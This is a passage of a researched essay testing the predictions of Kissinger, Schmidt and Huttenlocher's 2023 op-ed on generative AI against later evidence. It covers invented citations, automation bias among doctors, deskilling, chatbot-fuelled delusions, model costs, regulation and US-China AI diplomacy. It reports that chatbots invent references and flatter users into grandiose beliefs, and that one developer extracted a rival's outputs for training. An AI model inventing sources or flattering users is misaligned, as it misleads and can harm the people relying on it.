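Some models now invent sources far more often than others. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, several of them small and cheap, for references without letting them search the web. The share that Naser could not match to a real work ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor. These rates are slightly too high, because a check of 75 unmatched references found that eight were real.

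The best models of late 2026 do far better. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested models on Thai law. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations and Fable 5.2 one of 4,940, though weaker models still invented many. This test is probably easier than Kissinger's, because a guessed section number is more likely to exist than a guessed article title. Real citations also did not guarantee right answers. Even when the researchers supplied the sections the court had applied, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in only 72 to 92 per cent of their answers.

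Developers have also answered the op-ed's complaint that ChatGPT gave no citations, by letting chatbots search the web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten such systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier, and found that 3 to 13 per cent of their links led to pages that had probably never existed. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots and found that only 1 to 2 per cent of links were invented. However, at least 15 to 20 per cent of the claims in the answers were not supported by any page the search returned, and these claims were the least accurate. Working links throughout an answer give readers little reason to suspect the unsupported claims.

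Invented references have become more common in the scientific literature. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for them and published the results in The Lancet. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), they found at least one in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that four large collections of papers would take in 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. They inferred this from the rise in untraceable references since ChatGPT appeared, so they cannot say for certain which references a model made up. When they followed biology preprints into journals, 85.3 per cent of the suspect references remained after editing and peer review. Models have improved, but many more people now use them, and they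 don't always use the best ones.

### Wrong advice and the people who take it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected generative AI to make it worse, especially when its text sounds authoritative.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors, chosen at random, were offered the original recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*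 reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult them.

| Measure | Original advice | Advice with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The planted errors did harm, but the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include that baseline and found that wrong advice pushed accuracy below it. The trial also planted errors in half the cases, far more than a doctor would expect from a current model. It could therefore overstate the harm, or understate it, because doctors who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

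Machine answers can mislead people even without fluent prose. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestions were right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When they were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The review found no study that directly tests whether confident language adds to the effect, so the op-ed's claim about authoritative-sounding text is still only plausible.

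People can also trust machines too little. In a 2024 trial of 50 American doctors, recounted in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use it either overlooked its better answers or failed to draw them out. Medical Economics reports that roughly three-quarters of studies on the question find that people distrust and override algorithms, and that experts do so most. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher worried only about too much trust, but the doctors in these trials seem to have had more trouble telling good advice from bad.

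### Lost skills

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

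That drop is worrying, but nobody randomly assigned the doctors or patients to the earlier or later period, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Three months is also too short to tell a lasting loss from a temporary one.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

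| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent figure for the fall in the Polish study is about 0.73, just below that range, although the two studies counted different growths and the comparison is rough.

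Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' skill may have dipped only while they were using AI for their other patients, and recovered once the AI was gone. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI because it didn't improve their performance, so they lost no skill. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect in that group. On present evidence, the op-ed's word "atrophy" is too strong for colonoscopy.

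Students, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which was later published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints and withheld the answer, and a third with no AI. All three groups then took a test without help.

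KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Students with the tutor version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. Both the harm to learning and the overconfidence are close to what the op-ed predicted.

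The trial covered one school, one subject and a few weeks, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of use. The two chatbots also differed in accuracy as well as in how they responded. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions, whereas the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong, so some of the harm may have come from wrong answers rather than from how easily students got them.

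Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher hoped that a "dialectical pedagogy" using generative AI would make learning faster and more individual. The tutor was a simple version of that, and it prevented the harm but taught students no more than ordinary practice did. In a more encouraging later trial, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, in less time. But they tested the students straight after each lesson, and Harvard undergraduates are probably better than most at resisting the temptation to skip the work. Good tutoring software can apparently deliver some of the benefits Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher hoped for, but most students can also use an ordinary chatbot. Rismanchian, who worked on a June 2026 working paper called "Faster Completion, Less Learning",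 told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the "cognitive surrender" might extend from mathematical word problems to "writing, science, everything".

### Mystic religiosity

The forecast about religion is hard to test because Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher never define what would count as a resurgence. There are individual cases, such as the people Miles Klee described in Rolling Stone in May 2025, who had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths to them. One woman said it had called her partner a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker". Much of this testimony came from worried partners and relatives, and some of the believers may already have been ill.

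Flattery seems to explain these stories better than the op-ed does. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher imagined people submitting to a remote authority whose reasoning they could not follow, but the believers Klee described had a chatbot that agreed with them and told them they were special. OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update the month before because it flattered users too much. Flattery is also easier for a company to fix than reasoning that users can't follow.

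OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure covers delusions of every kind, not only religious ones, and does not show that ChatGPT caused them.

Surveys suggest that most American adults reject AI as a spiritual adviser, but that a large minority are open to it. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 73 per cent of American adults said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. In the same year Barna, a firm that studies American Christianity, found that about three in ten adults thought spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. Neither survey measured whether people revere AI itself. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a psalm may be a longtime believer using it much like a commentary.

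To show a resurgence, someone would have to find a change in belief or practice over time and connect it to AI, and nobody seems to have done so.

### Whether scepticism can be taught

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's remedy was "concerted skepticism", which they thought would take "rigorous training and copious practice". The Pakistani doctors had some of that training, but the planted errors still misled them. All of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes other recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from AI when they are also trained, but catching bad advice is a different skill from making good use of sound advice.

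Knowing that AI invents references is not enough to catch them either. Topaz began his audit after an AI tool inserted an invented reference into a commentary he was writing. He told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), that he studies AI, knew that it hallucinates and had checked every citation, but that a journal editor still found the fake. In a survey that Rao and colleagues cite, 87 per cent of respondents said they always verify references from AI, but 42 per cent admitted copying them without checking.

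The op-ed relies particularly on people questioning the machine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing people an AI system's reasons does not reliably reduce automation bias and can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. A model that can give a convincing wrong answer can often defend it convincingly when questioned.

Checking against something outside the model works better. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works and, if it does not, whether the Internet Archive has saved the page. Letting the models check and correct their links cut the share of broken ones from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. Naser found that when at least three models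 independently gave the same reference, it was real 95.6 per cent of the time.

None of this required users to become better sceptics, and the op-ed barely considered it. But a working link does not show that the page supports the claim, so someone still has to read the page. Users also cannot look up in an archive whether a diagnosis is right or a negotiating strategy is wise, and these questions are closer to the judgments that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher most wanted people to keep.

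## Control of the models, democracy and relations between states

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected the AI models that people come to rely on to have few owners. In The Wall Street Journal, they put the cost of training the largest models at "north of $1 billion" each. They inferred that such models might stay scarce for the next decade, with a few developers in control and everyone else subscribing. Power might start to spread through society and among states only after a "transitional stage", as older models became cheaper.

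### What a model costs

The figure was too high for early 2023. The most expensive model then was probably GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained but did not release until March. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated its cost in several ways, and Fortune (2024) reported a vaguer figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

| What the figure counts | Estimate for GPT-4 |
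|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Value the hardware lost over the model's whole development | $90 million |
| Altman's figure for training | More than $100 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

Schmidt's lower estimate to Congress was close to Altman's. Only the purchase price of the hardware comes near the op-ed's figure, and that hardware could later be used to train other models.

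Training costs then rose, but more slowly than some insiders expected. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that pace, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted billion-dollar models in 2024 and perhaps a $10 billion one by 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts public estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's.

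Some leading models cost much less. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("In a rare move, Anthropic publishes its loss curves").

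A formula that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use for other companies gives a rough idea of what 10²⁶ operations cost:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

If a chip's peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run achieves a quarter of that, and an hour on the chip costs $2, the total cost is about $225 million. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers, would raise the cost because it uses chips less efficiently, while newer chips would lower it.

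But the final training run is a small part of what a leading developer spends. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of which went on final runs for models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models it did not release. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company expects far larger bills. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher overstated the price of a model, but they were right that few organisations could afford to compete.

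### Few leaders, many followers

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that cheaper training runs do not undermine the case for concentration. Kaplan thinks that better algorithms have recently contributed more to progress than bigger runs, but that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding those algorithms takes many experiments.

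Large models are no longer scarce. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that outsiders may have overestimated the size of some models, and it also makes size a poor guide to which models matter.

There are still only a few leading developers. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counted four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 ranking in which closed models took the first four places and open-weight models the next four.

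Computing power is less concentrated than this ranking might suggest, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta about a tenth. But both companies also use theirs for advertising and other business, and Google rents out much of its share. The five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half the world total.

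OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's computing power may grow quickly. Together they had 15 to 20 per cent. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in two and a half years. Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data centre from its competitor xAI, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

The technology began to spread sooner than Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected. Meta announced LLaMA on the day the op-ed appeared. LLaMA is the first entry in the timeline of open-weight models that Lambert showed students at Harvard in *Open Language Models* (2026). But early open models were weak. On SemiAnalysis's combined score, which sets the best result of the period at 100, Llama 2 got 39.9 in 2023, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap only in July 2024, and in December a Chinese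 one, DeepSeek V3, matched GPT-4o. The op-ed's transitional stage therefore happened, but it lasted about a year and a half, and the leaders were still ahead when it ended.

By late 2026 open-weight models lagged closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first matched its score. On 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January.

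Other tests give a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured hacking and related skills. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November on the company's own capability index, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That 6.9-point difference is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

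According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 also fell, from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to 7 cents two years later. Mozilla, which favours open software, reports that the best open model costs 60 per cent as much as the best closed model and scores three points lower.

Control has thus become concentrated while the models themselves have spread. In one passage the op-ed predicted something like this, that control would be concentrated "even as" the benefits of using the models spread. It did not predict that rivals would give away models only a few months behind the best. Anyone with enough hardware can now run and modify a model that would have been the best in the world in the summer, and no company can withdraw it. The few leading developers still decide what comes next and see it before anyone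 else.

### Democracy and hidden reasons

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher ask, "What becomes of democracy in such a world?" but don't quite explain the danger. The worry follows from their claim that the machine's reasoning is hidden. Citizens can argue about a policy because they can hear one another's reasons and reject them. If a seemingly omniscient machine supplies the answer and nobody can follow its reasoning, citizens have no reasons to dispute and can only obey or refuse.

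Santiago Ramos, executive editor of the online magazine Wisdom of Crowds, developed the argument in 2024, after Google's Gemini drew a Viking with African features. He called democracy a bet that people can be trusted to deliberate, choose between goods and write just laws. He argued that technocracy already weakens that bet, because it lets people choose society's goals but leaves the means to experts. Ramos feared that those experts would come to draw their authority from AI, that "Trust the experts" would become "Trust the machine", and that leaders would consult AI as ancient kings consulted oracles. This could happen even if the AI were not superintelligent, as long as enough people thought it authoritative.

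This combines two arguments. The first, which Plato made on behalf of philosophers, is that whoever knows most should rule. The philosopher David Estlund replied in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not give anyone the right to command, and his reply works just as well against a machine. The second argument, about hiddenness, is harder to answer because it applies even to a machine that is always right. John Danaher had already made it more carefully in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), which argues that good results are not enough to make a decision legitimate if the people subject to it cannot take part in making it or understand it.

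Few voters can follow the models a central bank uses to set interest rates. They accept this because the bankers publish their reasons, answer questions from elected politicians and can lose their jobs. A government that uses AI can keep the same safeguards as long as a named official has to defend each decision and can reject the machine's advice. The danger is that officials will stop defending their decisions or rejecting its advice, out of automation bias or because they can blame the machine.

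The systems governments have actually used are more modest than an oracle. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised that it would rid government contracts of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for it. A court later put the head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest in an inquiry into rigged tenders, a reminder that people still control such a system. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, came closer to Ramos's picture when he said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT for a second opinion. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT, but Kristersson still made the decisions.

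The most harmful example, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, did not involve machine learning. From 2016 it spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly over the year, compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, and demanded repayment of any difference. It sent unlawful demands to more than 400,000 people, who then had to prove that they owed nothing. Officials used the arithmetic to avoid answering for the demands, even though it was simple, which suggests that a government's willingness to explain itself matters more than whether its software can be explained.

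### Persuasion and fake advertisements

A separate threat is that someone may be using AI to change what voters believe, even though voters still make the decisions. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

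The chatbot answered each person's own reasons with evidence, unlike the authority the op-ed describes, which people obey without hearing its reasons. But a model that can correct false beliefs this way can presumably also persuade some people of something false.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher predicted that AI-generated videos and advertisements would misrepresent candidates' positions. In January 2024, a recorded phone call imitating Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's presidential primary, which Biden won. In October 2025, early in the campaign for the 2026 midterms, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Schumer had really said the words in the video, but to a reporter and not on camera.

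The forecast that campaigners would use such fakes was therefore right, but examples like these cannot show whether the fakes change many votes.

### Norms and laws

The op-ed calls for "strong cultural norms, rather than legal enforcement" to limit people's reliance on machines "as arbiters of reality", not to regulate models. The European Union has nevertheless legislated on reliance. Under its AI Act of 2024, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Training with a similar purpose did not protect the Pakistani doctors from this bias, so Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were probably right that law could do little here, though there is little evidence that norms have done better.

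Governments have gone further in controlling the models themselves. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had been able since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but in June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary scheme giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher complained in 2023 that Washington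 had not addressed the changes AI would bring, but by mid-2026 the government could take a model off the market under rules it had hardly explained.

Legislators also struggle to define which models to regulate. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold one-tenth as high.

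Voluntary limits have the same problem. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and go below each limit only once they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss doesn't measure what later training adds. According to figures reported by 机器之心, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). A limit set between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Amodei has said that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Such promises are also norms, and a company under pressure from competitors can drop them.

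### Data, chips and Kant

The op-ed warns that imperialism might turn to "acquiring and monopolizing data" unless countries share the technology. States have mostly competed over chips instead. The op-ed does not mention that the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, four months before it was published.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher did not describe one use of data that has since mattered, which is training a model on a competitor's output. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. This is much cheaper than repeating the original research, and it may be one reason why other developers stay so close behind the leading ones. There are also smaller disputes over who may use a people's data. Mozilla reports that a broadcaster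 in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them.

Export controls have not kept China far behind. By Raschka's measure, its best open model is about three months ahead of America's, and Chinese developers give such models away rather than monopolising them. American companies still earn most of the money, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

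Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher thought that global harmonisation would have to come "either by perception or by catastrophe", as Immanuel Kant had predicted three centuries ago. Kant wrote about this less than two and a half centuries before the op-ed, in *Idea for a Universal History* (1784) and *Perpetual Peace* (1795). The paraphrase is fair, but "harmonization" is a vague word for what he described, and the paraphrase misses that in the earlier essay catastrophe leads to perception. There, wars and their devastation eventually drive states into a federation that reason could have recommended without so much suffering. In the later essay, Kant preferred a league of free states to a world government, which he feared would become a despotism.

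Kissinger doubted that the nuclear precedent would help much. He told CBS in May 2023 that in earlier arms races people could develop plausible theories about how to prevail, whereas AI was "a totally new problem intellectually" (Bove, 2023, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*).

Axios reported in September 2026 that the two main rivals, the United States and China, had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI,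 but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. A promise that neither side has written down is hard to verify, and Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had argued in 2019 that arms control depends on disclosure.

Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. No single catastrophe forced these efforts, so the perception of risk has had some effect. So far it has led to talks and a deadline, but no common rules.
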